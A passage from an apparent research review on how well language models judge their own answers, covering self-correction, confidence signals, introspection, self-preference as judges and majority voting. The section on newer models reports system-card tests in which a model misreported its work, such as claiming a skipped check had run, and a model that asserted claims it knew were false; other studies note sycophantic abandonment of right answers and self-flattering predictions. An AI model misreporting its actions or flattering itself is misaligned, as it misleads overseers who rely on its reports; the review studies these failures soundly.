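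More recent studies measure these abilities separately. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, collected 346 wrong solutions that three older models gave to school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong, while Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10%. Yet when prompted to check and correct their work, GPT-3.5 corrected 27% and Claude 3 Haiku 29%. A model can correct an error without detecting it if it solves the problem again and happens to get it right.

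Li gave the models only wrong solutions to judge, so GPT-3.5's 82% detection rate could reflect a tendency to reject any solution. Li also reports that the most accurate model, DeepSeek-Chat, repaired the smallest share of its errors, and suggests that stronger models make deeper errors. This is reasonable and fits what Luo and colleagues found about detection, but DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors and repaired five, which is too few to establish a difference in repair rates.

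Repairs are only half of the account, because a model can also spoil an answer that was right. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted both for 29 open models on three sets of questions. The net effect follows from three numbers:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

Here a is the share of first answers that are right, r is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and h is the share of right answers that it spoils. On yes-or-no questions about a text, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. But 89.3% of its answers had been right, so there was far more to spoil than to repair:

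0.107 × 0.350 − 0.893 × 0.054 ≈ −0.011

Revision lowered its accuracy by about one point. If half of its first answers had been right, the same two rates would have raised its accuracy by almost 15 points. Like verifier gain, the benefit of revision can shrink or turn into a loss as a model gets better at answering.

In Zhang's data, revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. When the instructions pushed harder for a different answer, the number of correct answers spoiled rose by more than the number of wrong answers repaired. Revising only some answers may work better. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but reached 86.0% when a trained classifier chose which answers to revise, using features of the first answer. Zhang treats this result as exploratory because the surviving records don't establish that the classifier's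 test was independent of its training.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, had eight open models write their reasoning one step at a time, name the first faulty step, and restart from the step before it. Restarting from a point before the first error led to a right answer 2.7 times as often as restarting from a point after it. Larger models were better at finding that point. The reference location of the first error was the consensus of three Claude models, which all agreed in 68% of cases, so these results are better for comparing methods than for measuring absolute accuracy.

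The models had no answer key, so they had to decide for themselves which solutions needed work. Across all their checks, they flagged about 76% of wrong solutions and approved about 75% of right ones. The procedure corrected 10.8% of the solutions that were wrong at first and introduced errors into 3.9% of those that were right.

Over repeated rounds, the models flagged more and more of the wrong solutions but approved a far smaller share of the correct ones. Samanta and colleagues conclude that models increasingly fail to recognise correct answers. But much of this decline could come from the procedure itself, which removes a solution as soon as the model approves it. Suppose a model checks 100 correct solutions, approves 80 and rejects 20. If it then writes the same 20 solutions again and rejects them for the same reasons, its approval rate for correct solutions falls from 80% to 0%, even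 though its way of checking hasn't changed.

Extra rounds of checking put the remaining right solutions at risk, since the model can replace them with wrong ones each time it rejects them. Samanta and colleagues also tried a check in which the model wrote questions about the facts and calculations in a solution, then answered them without seeing the solution. This raised the share of wrong solutions it flagged from 55% to 59% without rejecting more right ones. The small gain is consistent with the idea that seeing a solution makes a model more inclined to accept it.

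Being able to explain a mistake afterwards is different from being able to avoid it. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to pick out answers by a teenage author. DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence before it knew who had written each answer. Once it knew, its explanations were the most self-critical, and 68 of 114 contained some form of the word "stereotype". One model can't establish a general rule, but being able to describe the bias had not kept it out of DeepSeek V4's judgments.

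### Results on newer models

Newer models have since replaced the ones Kaddour and colleagues tested and the strongest ones in Luo and colleagues' study. The self-correction experiments used open models or even older commercial ones. The evidence on models released in the second half of 2026 is mainly about what they claim when they finish a task.

Some agents' claims of success are fairly reliable. In *CodeActionBench*, Astra solved 55 of 75 robot tasks (73%). It announced success on 57 tasks and had solved 54 of them (95%). The two set-ups that used Opus solved 49% and 45% of their tasks overall, and each had solved 73% of the tasks on which it announced success. These agents could see the scene and sense contact with objects, so the results don't show that the same models would judge an unfamiliar code patch equally well by reading it.

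System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, also describe improvements in honest reporting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test using coding tasks that can lead a model to misreport its work, for example by claiming to have run a check that it skipped. The older GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the search tool was unavailable, and Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. Both tests measure whether a model reports its actions truthfully, not whether its verdicts are accurate. An agent that ran a weak check and truthfully reported that its code passed would do well on the first test even if the code were broken.

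In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which the model answered confidently although it was unsure. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but made up facts slightly more often, so it had not become better at judging when to hold back. Prompts can also widen the gap between what a model knows and what it states. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert claims it knew to be false.

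## Whether a model knows more about its answers than an observer could

A model can judge many of its answers correctly from the difficulty of the question alone. Most models can correctly name the capital of France, but few can name the birthplace of a minor composer, so a judge that approves answers to easy questions and rejects answers to hard ones will usually be right. Difficulty is a proxy for correctness that anyone who reads the question can estimate.

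Question difficulty could explain much of models' success at evaluating their own answers, since Kadavath and colleagues' largest model could often predict from a trivia question alone whether it would answer correctly. If models rely mostly on difficulty, another model should predict their mistakes about as well as they do. But a model should predict its own mistakes better than another model can if its judgment depends on something internal, such as whether it retrieved a fact or guessed.

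### Predicting another model's mistakes

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained two small models from 2024, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to predict from a question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects. Llama's predictions were right 69.35% of the time and Qwen's 69.0%. But Llama answered about 66% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have worked nearly as well. The similar scores may only mean that neither model learned much from the questions.

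When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers, including Llama's own. Qwen had more knowledge of the material, with 72% accuracy on the benchmark, and this helped more than having written the answer.

Xiao and colleagues then trained a single predictor, built on Qwen3-8B, on records of the questions eight models were asked, their responses, and whether each response was right. On average, its AUROC was 0.041 higher than that of eight separate predictors, each trained on one model's records. In a version that saw only the question and the chosen option, removing the answering model's name lowered the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847, so most of what the predictor had learned applied to any model.

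The predictor also worked on Phi-3-mini, although it had no access to that model's record. Its AUROC for Phi's answers was 0.876, compared with 0.643 for Phi's own P(True). This isn't a fair test of self-knowledge, because the predictor was trained on tens of thousands of graded answers and Phi had no such training.

The predictor used more than the question's difficulty. Adding the chosen option to the question raised its accuracy by about 7 points, presumably because it could often determine whether that option was right. Adding the rest of the response raised accuracy again. A response's wording can show signs of doubt, as when a model writes "I believe the answer is 4" instead of "4". An observer has access to all of this information. The 2026 version of *Generalized Correctness Models* concludes that models are no better than others at judging their own answers, but limits this conclusion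 to "several settings we test".

Models' predictions of their own behaviour also show little knowledge specific to themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) gave nine behavioural tests to a group of models that included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. In a test of sycophancy, for example, each model had to predict how often it would abandon a right answer when a user objected, in each of several academic subjects. Even when the models could see the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.24 with what they did. When the models were asked to predict the behaviour of "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28. Averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave a correlation of 0.35.

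One of the nine tests measured how often a model answered questions correctly in each subject. The correlation was 0.43 when the models predicted their own results and 0.40 when they predicted those of AI agents in general. This is weaker support for the difficulty hypothesis than it appears, because self-knowledge had less chance to show on this test than on the others. The models did poorly in the same subjects, and Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a model. Predicting results for a whole subject is also a different task from judging one answer.

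The models made more flattering predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general. They predicted higher scores for themselves and, on the six tests of harmful behaviour, rates of such behaviour about 9 points lower.

### Questions on which models differ

Ashuach and colleagues argue that comparisons like these can hide private information, because models succeed and fail on mostly the same questions. To look for it, they trained linear probes on the activations of three small models reading questions from three factual and two mathematical datasets. For each model, they compared a probe on its own activations with probes on the other models' activations. Across all the questions, the probe on a model's own activations had no consistent advantage.

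They then looked only at the questions that one model got right and another got wrong. For facts, a model's own activations now predicted its success better in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Ashuach and colleagues put the advantage at about 5%, which is a share of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect score:

gap closed = (own AUROC − best outside AUROC) / (1 − best outside AUROC)

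The advantage in AUROC itself is smaller. When a fourth model was added as an observer, a probe on Gemma-2-9B's own activations scored 0.034 higher on trivia than the best outside probe, which closed 6.8% of the gap to a perfect score. These figures imply that Gemma's own probe scored about 0.53 and the outside probe about 0.50, or chance. Both scores are averages over all layers, including early ones that contain little useful information. At the best layer, the scores were about 0.56 and 0.48.

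This is still evidence of private information. If the activations contained only public facts about the question, it would hardly matter which model's activations the probe used. But the information had little practical use, because on the full set of questions an outside model predicted success about as well.

An advantage for facts makes sense, since whether a small model has memorised a composer's birthplace depends partly on accidents of its training. The advantage appeared only after about the first quarter of the layers and then grew, as one would expect if the model were gradually retrieving a memory.

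Most of the signal in factual questions seems to come from the models' familiarity with the people and things mentioned, whatever the question asks about them. Ashuach and colleagues replaced each question with a sentence that listed only its names and nouns. Probes on these sentences kept between 54% and 75% of their performance above chance on the three factual datasets.

For mathematics, probes on a model's own activations did no better than probes on another model's, and on school problems they often did worse. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a mathematics problem lies in its structure, which any model can detect. But the probes used activations from before the model had written any working, when a slip such as 14 × 4 = 57 had not yet happened. A model may still have private information about a solution it has just finished.

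### A confidence signal just after the answer

Gemma 3 27B rejected nearly every answer that Kumaran and colleagues took from an unrelated question, and question difficulty can't explain this. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traced the computation step by step to find out where a model's confidence in an answer comes from. The prompt showed Gemma a trivia question and its own answer, then a line break, then instructions for rating its confidence that ended in a colon. Gemma wrote its rating after the colon.

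The order matters because a language model's attention mechanism lets the computation at each token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. At the line break, Gemma has processed the question and the answer but not the request for a rating, so any confidence signal there must be one the model computes without that request.

Kumaran and colleagues intervened on the activations at the line break in several ways:

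- Adding a pattern typical of high confidence raised the later rating, and adding one typical of low confidence lowered it. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the same intervention worked best in layers 30 to 35, which suggests that the signal forms at the line break and moves to the colon.
- Replacing the answer with an average over other answers drove confident ratings down to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back part of the confidence.
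- Copying the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating. Copying them between two high-confidence questions had no such effect, so the change did not come merely from disturbing the model.

They also cut links between tokens. When they stopped the final colon from drawing directly on the question and answer, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control. With a shorter prompt, stopping it from drawing on the line break changed about 21% of ratings. Gemma therefore seems to work out its confidence early and look it up later, but these effects are modest, so it may also use other routes.

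The activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, whereas six measures based on log-probability together explained 10%, so the signal was not just a summary of the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words. Kumaran and colleagues call this a richer evaluation of the answer, but Gemma's stated confidence predicted correctness no better than the average log-probability of the answer did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). At least some of what the signal adds must therefore concern something other than whether the answer is right.

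The same signal is involved in yes-or-no verdicts. Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe on the line-break activations to predict whether Gemma would approve its answer. Among wrong answers, the probe's AUROC was 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of log-probability and stated confidence. The verdict was therefore largely settled before Gemma was asked for it. Because all these answers were wrong, the 0.958 measures how well the probe predicted Gemma's verdicts, not how well it detected errors.

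Interventions suggest that the signal at the line break helps the model detect errors, but that the model doesn't rely on it alone. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer with an average, Gemma's sensitivity to errors (d′) fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the activations at the line break raised it to 0.89. But erasing the signal only at the line break didn't reduce sensitivity, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much the same information. In the middle layers, erasing the signal at both positions reduced sensitivity more than erasing it at the last token alone.

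Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether the signal was a measure of question difficulty. They used a second probe to estimate from Gemma's activations whether the model knew the answer to a question. The two probes' weights were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.007, which they take to show that the signals are independent. This is limited evidence of independence, because two probes can have weights at right angles even if their outputs always agree. This happens when each probe uses a different activation and the two activations always rise and fall together.

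A better argument is that the line-break signal still helped predict which answers Gemma would change, and which changes would succeed, in regressions that controlled for the estimate of Gemma's knowledge.

The results on predicting successful changes are the most interesting, because they concern truth as well as the model's behaviour. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. Its stated confidence, log-probabilities and verdicts did not predict which new answers were right (AUROC 0.475), but the probe did slightly better than chance (0.614). If this signal were stronger, a developer could use it to decide which errors deserve a second attempt. Neither of these studies tested whether another model could have made the same prediction from the question and answer.

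### Confidence as readiness to commit

In experiments on abstaining, Kumaran and colleagues found that models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than calibrated log-probability did. Yet in all four models they tested, stated confidence helped predict when the model would decline to answer, even after they controlled for log-probability. This result needs some explanation, because stated confidence was the less accurate of the two signals.

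In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, published in June 2026, models answered a question and rated their confidence. In a separate step, they decided whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness at the same position reached about 0.66.

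Some gap of this kind is expected even when the signal contains only evidence about the truth, so the gap alone does not show that the signal is about commitment. Suppose confidence is a model's best estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, and the model shows the answer whenever confidence is above a threshold and withholds it otherwise. Confidence would then perfectly predict whether the model shows an answer, but it would predict whether the answer is correct only as well as the model's knowledge allowed.

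The June study tests this possibility by removing from stated confidence everything calibrated log-probability could account for. If confidence were only an estimate of correctness, the remainder should be noise. In four models without extended reasoning, on two benchmarks, the remainder still predicted the decision to commit (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). When stated confidence was instead subtracted from log-probability, what remained of log-probability still predicted correctness (0.69). So part of stated confidence influenced or reflected the decision but had no consistent connection with correctness.

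The argument relies on log-probability capturing most of what the model knows about correctness, which may not hold for models that reason before answering. In four of seven comparisons with such models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than log-probability did. Confidence still predicted commitment better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and benchmark, but the subtraction is less informative for these models.

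The probes in Gemma 4 provide a second argument. The probe for correctness did about as well as the model's log-probability and stated confidence combined, while the probe for the decision beat the same measures by about 0.12. The activations therefore contained information that these measures missed, but it was about what the model would do rather than whether its answer was correct.

A "yes" verdict also commits the model to its answer, so a signal of readiness to commit would predict verdicts, as would a signal of correctness. The earlier result of 0.958 for Gemma's verdicts is therefore consistent with either signal. The ability to predict which corrections would succeed is harder to explain as readiness to commit, but it was small.

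A model's readiness to commit to an answer is somewhat related to whether the answer is true. In every combination of model and benchmark in the June study, models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by about 3 to 26 percentage points. This readiness seems to depend on the model as well as on the evidence for the answer, though it usually rises with the evidence.

### Delegation games

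*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) measured how models use their confidence without asking them to state it. The design comes from experiments in which animals can skip trials they find too hard. In the Delegate Game, a model first takes a test alone. Later it plays with a teammate, whose record on 50 earlier questions appears in the prompt. The model either answers each new question or hands it to the teammate, aiming for the most correct answers between them. A model that can predict which questions it will get wrong should hand those over.

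The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the analysis usefully separates difficulty from self-knowledge. Ackerman measured how well a model's choices matched its earlier successes and failures after removing the effect of visible signs of difficulty. These signs included the subject, the length of the question and, where available, human ratings. For some models, they also included the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the remaining correlation never exceeded 0.3. When Ackerman compared choices with the uncertainty in a model's token probabilities instead, the correlation reached nearly 0.5.

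Signs of difficulty often influenced the decision to delegate as much as the model's own uncertainty did, and the models used them badly. Nearly 30% of the features that predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever led its team to a higher score than the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 points on two of the four sets.

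OpenAI's models, GPT-5 most of all, tended to answer for themselves more often than their teammate's record justified. This poor play doesn't necessarily mean they lacked self-knowledge. A model may know which of its answers are doubtful and still keep them, just as Gemma approved answers too readily for the evidence it had.

Ackerman's controls also don't rule out the use of information that an observer could have. A question can be hard for language models in general without being long, technical or obscure to people. Another language model might detect this difficulty, but the game had no outside observer.

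Ackerman's Second Chance Game depends more directly on self-knowledge. The prompt repeats a question from the earlier test, tells the model that its previous answer was wrong without showing that answer, and asks for a different one. To avoid repeating itself, the model has to work out what it would have said. In a control version, the prompt says that the previous response was lost.

Many models changed their answers more often in the real game than in the control. Ackerman could rule out random choice, a preference for implausible options, and added randomness as explanations for this in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini on both multiple-choice sets. Even the best models achieved only about half the improvement over the control that perfect play would have. Being able to predict its own answer also does not mean a model can tell whether that answer is right.

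### Two conditions for introspection

Singh and colleagues set two conditions a test must meet for success to count as evidence of introspection. One is privileged access, and the other is second-order computation, which means that the model's report must come from a representation of one of its own states. For example, "my answer was a guess" describes the process that produced an answer, unlike "the capital of Australia is Canberra", which describes Australia.

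Some experiments fail to establish even privileged access. In one, researchers sorted sentences about right and wrong conduct into two groups according to a model's activations, then had the model predict the group for new sentences. The model did well, which looked like knowledge of its own activations. But Singh and colleagues, a separate team, found that simple classifiers did at least as well using only the model's representations of the words before any layer had processed them.

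Second-order computation is harder to establish because accurate reports are not enough to show it. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. If tampering always makes them larger, the rule will report tampering reliably. It responds to an internal state, but nothing in it represents tampering.

Of the results on correctness, the advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found on factual questions comes closest to privileged access, at least relative to other models of similar size. But it was a probe that showed this advantage, and their experiment did not test whether the model uses the same information when it judges its own answers. The advantage also does not involve second-order computation, since a trace of whether the model retrieved a fact need not represent anything about retrieval.

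Models with special training have done better on tests of privileged access. Singh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o to make choices according to randomly selected preferences, such as how much the size of a flat should count against its price. The model's reports of these preferences correlated at 0.54 with its choices. An observer could not have guessed the preferences from the prompt. But the model might have recalled a fact about its preferences stored during training, without monitoring how it made any particular choice.

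Kumaran and colleagues also call the confidence signal after the answer "second-order", a term from neuroscience for an evaluation that is partly independent of the process that chose the answer. Their evidence supports that description, but Singh and colleagues' condition is stricter. Judging that Canberra fits the question about Australia does not meet it, because that judgment is still about Australia. Gemma could also detect errors in answers that another model had written, which suggests that the check does not depend on having produced the answer. Neither those experiments nor Ackerman's games included an outside observer, so they cannot establish privileged access. None of these results establishes both conditions.

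A model's judgment of an answer can track truth without private information or a representation of the model's own states. For example, it can check an answer to 14 × 14 by recalculating. Qwen judged Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did because it knew more about their subjects. A more knowledgeable model is often a better judge of whether an answer is right than the model that wrote it.

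Even meeting both conditions would not ensure that a model's self-evaluation tracks truth. A model could have private knowledge of its readiness to commit to an answer, represent it as such and report it accurately, and still be ready to commit to a wrong answer such as 197.

A model's private information about its answers matters most when no available checker has the relevant facts. If a model names the birthplace of an obscure composer, another model may be unable to tell whether the answer is right, but the first model's activations may show whether it retrieved the name or made it up. The activations are evidence of how the answer arose, which usually correlates with whether it is correct. But a model can also retrieve a mistake it learned from its training text, and its activations may then look the same as they would for a fact.

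## Agreement with itself and preference for its own answers

Many self-checks amount to solving the problem again and approving the first answer if the two match. This catches random errors but misses any error the model makes every time. For example, a model that learned a false birthplace from its training text will probably give the same one when a user asks it to check.

### Solving the problem again

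Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 800 right, and then solves each one again with the same 80% accuracy. If its errors are independent, it also gets about 80% of the 200 questions it missed right the second time, which corrects about 160 of them. If each wrong second answer has, say, a one in ten chance of matching the wrong first answer, the model repeats about 4 of its original errors. If its errors are shared between attempts, it might repeat 160 of its 200 wrong answers, correct 20 and replace the other 20 with different wrong answers.

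| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved (of 800) | 640 | 780 |
| Wrong answers approved (of 200) | 4 | 160 |
| Verdicts that are right | 83.6% | 82.0% |
| Approved answers that are right | 99.4% | 83.0% |

The second attempts are equally accurate in both columns, and the verdicts are nearly equally accurate. But an approved answer is almost certain to be correct in one column, while in the other, approval raises the chance that it is correct by only three percentage points.

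Real errors are a mixture of the two kinds. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separated them in Fermi estimates (rough guesses at quantities) by splitting each attempt's error into the model's average error on that question and the attempt's deviation from that average. The deviations of two attempts were almost uncorrelated (between −0.010 and 0.032), so taking more attempts would average them out but would not remove the average error, which is present in every attempt.

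*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a checker's failure comes from repeated errors, using six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged its own earlier answers in a new conversation, and on average the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. Jin and colleagues then hid the first answer and had the models solve the problem again. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave the same answer or a compatible one 79.0% of the time. Hiding the answer should remove any pull towards agreeing with it, so most of these errors must have another source.

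All six models also accepted their own errors more readily than those of other models, although the prompt did not reveal which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how easy each model's errors were to accept, Jin and colleagues found that the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for a model's own errors. At those odds, a judge that accepts half of other models' errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

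Answers about medical images are hard to check because the proposed answer gives little help in testing it. With an equation, a model can substitute the proposed solution and see whether the two sides match. A model can also inspect the steps of a solution without solving the problem again. *AgentV-RL* (2026) uses, for comparison, a grading prompt that tells the model to inspect the steps and not write a new solution.

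*Hard2Verify* (2025) gives some support to this approach. Three models checked their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems and judged steps correctly more often than they had written them correctly. A model that approved every step would have scored the same on both, so on problems where most steps were right, the models must have recognised some of their bad ones. But inspecting steps can still miss a shared error such as 14 × 4 = 57.

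### When one model checks another

If shared errors are the problem, a checker should do better when checking a model unlike itself. Lu and colleagues tested this with 37 open models of up to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku and school mathematics to science questions. Verifier gain, the improvement from keeping only approved answers, was smallest when models checked their own solutions, somewhat larger when they checked other models from the same family, and largest when they checked models from other families.

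Lu and colleagues measured similarity directly by converting the solutions of 12 models into lists of numbers that represent the solutions' meaning, then comparing these lists between models. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong answers. For models from different families, the gain also fell as similarity rose. Within families, the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

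Among the 21 models with training beyond text prediction, those that solved more problems accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves and their own model family, but a slightly smaller share from other families. Training in reasoning had a similar effect, raising the accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 35.4 points on average while their gain from checking their own answers fell.

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from a separate check because they have already checked their work while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "reconsider", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama3 and Qwen2.5. Such phrases are weak evidence that a useful check took place. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) has a category for checks that repair nothing, such as when a model recomputes a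 result and gets the same answer, 70.

Still, the explanation is plausible. If a model has corrected the errors it can find, the wrong answers that remain are the ones its checks miss. It will accept most of these on a second look, so its acceptance rate can be high even if its checking has improved. The better results of strong models on other families' work fit this account, because those solutions still contain errors that the strong models can find.

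The benefit of checking also depends on the task. Checking a finished Sudoku only requires looking for repeated digits, which is much easier than filling in the grid, but checking a fact takes roughly the same knowledge as recalling it. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from checking on logical and mathematical tasks than on tasks that depend on knowledge, although models gained little from checking themselves on any of them.

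None of this requires a model to favour its own work. Even a model indifferent to authorship would accept more of its own errors than another model's, because its own are all on questions it got wrong, whereas the other model's include some on questions it can solve. To detect a preference for its own answers, an experimenter has to compare answers to the same question.

### Deserved and undeserved preference

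In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models judging news summaries could recognise their own and tended to prefer them. Later work called this self-preference, or even narcissism. But a judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B compare its own responses with those of Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen preferred its own 52.3% of the time, while a panel of three other models preferred Qwen's 54.5% of the time. By the panel's standard, Qwen slightly underrated its own responses.

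Chen and colleagues measured bias as the difference between these two rates and found that it shrank as models grew, from 41.7 points for the smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to 2.1 for the 14B version. But a very small model could appear strongly biased just by choosing at random, because it would pick its own answer about half the time even though that answer is nearly always worse than the other model's.

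Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a control for this. They take a question on which the judge's answer is worse than a rival's and record the probability that the judge chooses its own answer anyway. They then replace the judge's answer with one from a third model that is also worse than the rival's, and ask again. The judge now has no answer of its own to prefer, but the question is just as hard for it. Only the difference between the two probabilities counts as self-preference:

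self-preference = P(chooses its own worse answer) − P(chooses another model's worse answer)

They applied the control to the experiments of four earlier papers, with 16 judges in all. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Task | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Self-preference after the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Following instructions | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | Following instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
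| Llama-3.2-3B | Exam questions | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Exam questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Exam questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Qwen2.5-0.5B did choose almost at random, and it treated other models' bad answers just like its own.

On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared. The paper's abstract can be misread to mean that 89.6% remained, but its conclusion puts the remainder at 10.4%. The 89.6% matches the average percentage reduction across the 50 comparisons other than the news summaries. Some of those reductions exceed 100% because the effect reversed. Average self-preference in the same comparisons fell from about 39 to about 5 percentage points. The effect lost statistical significance in about half of all the experiments.

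The control reversed the result for news summaries, the task behind the 2024 claim. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose other models' weaker summaries more often than their own, by 18 to 23 points. GPT-5's rankings determined which summaries were weaker, so errors in them could have contributed to the reversal.

The remaining self-preference was mainly in larger models. Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own answers in mathematics, programming and exam questions, and the 70B Llama models did so in programming and exam questions. Gemma-2-9B favoured its own answers on open-ended tasks. However, strong models make few errors to test this on, and the mathematics result for Qwen2.5-72B depends on only 20 errors.

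Some of the remainder could again come from re-solving, if a judge works out an exam question, reaches the same wrong option as before and votes for it without recognising the answer as its own. A third model's wrong answer would often be a different option, so it wouldn't benefit in this way. Roytburg and colleagues also ran a version in which the third model had given the same wrong answer as the judge, and the results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise. Repeated errors are therefore unlikely to explain the whole remainder.

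Not all models favour their own responses. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between paired responses that two other models had scored almost equally. Eight models favoured their own responses, nine favoured those of others, and three showed almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own responses most strongly, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme and usually preferred other models' responses. These figures may partly reflect the judges' taste in responses. The baseline corrects for how consistently a judge chooses when the order changes, but a judge that both likes and writes long responses would still seem to favour itself.

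Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style altogether by having ten models, among them Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each select 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The models then scored their own and one another's selections on a seven-point scale, and seven of the ten gave their own higher scores on average. When Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, the advantage fell to 0.003 points, compared with 0.18 with all ten judges.

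In a second experiment, the prompt described a selection as either the judge's own or another language model's. Selections labeled as the judge's own scored about 4.9 and those labeled as another model's scored about 4.5, regardless of which model had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own. Story elements have no correct answer, so this doesn't show that the label would make a judge accept a wrong sum. But it fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that confidence rises when an answer appears in the model's own turn.

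Developers can remove the effect of a label by hiding who wrote an answer, but shared errors remain. The models in Jin and colleagues' study accepted their own errors more readily even without a label.

### Agreement among a model's own answers

Drawing many answers to a question and taking the most common one, a method called self-consistency, often improves accuracy. Many systems also use the level of agreement as a measure of confidence.

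Majority voting works when the right answer is the model's most common answer to that question. Voting makes the most common answer more likely to be selected, whether or not it is true. For example, if there are only two possible answers and each sample has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of 51 samples will be right about 93% of the time. If each sample has a 40% chance, the majority will be wrong about 93% of the time.

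In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) examined how often popular answers are wrong. Fifty-three students on a graduate course each drew 50 samples per question from versions of GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, for a total of 265,000 samples. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number.

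Agreement predicted whether the majority answer was right in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. It did better in mathematics, where wrong answers have more room to scatter. The largest model had the strongest agreement on the science questions and gained least from it:

| Model, on science questions | Majority answers that are right | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Right when agreement is at least 80% |
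|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% |

The rows cover slightly different sets of questions, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini without step-by-step reasoning answered the same ones. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time, so strong agreement raised the chance of a right answer by only about four percentage points.

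Chance can't explain most of these errors. On 28% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tested it. A few of the questions seem ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. The position of the options also played a part, since some of the agreement was on a letter rather than an answer. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content across the orders for only 35% of them.

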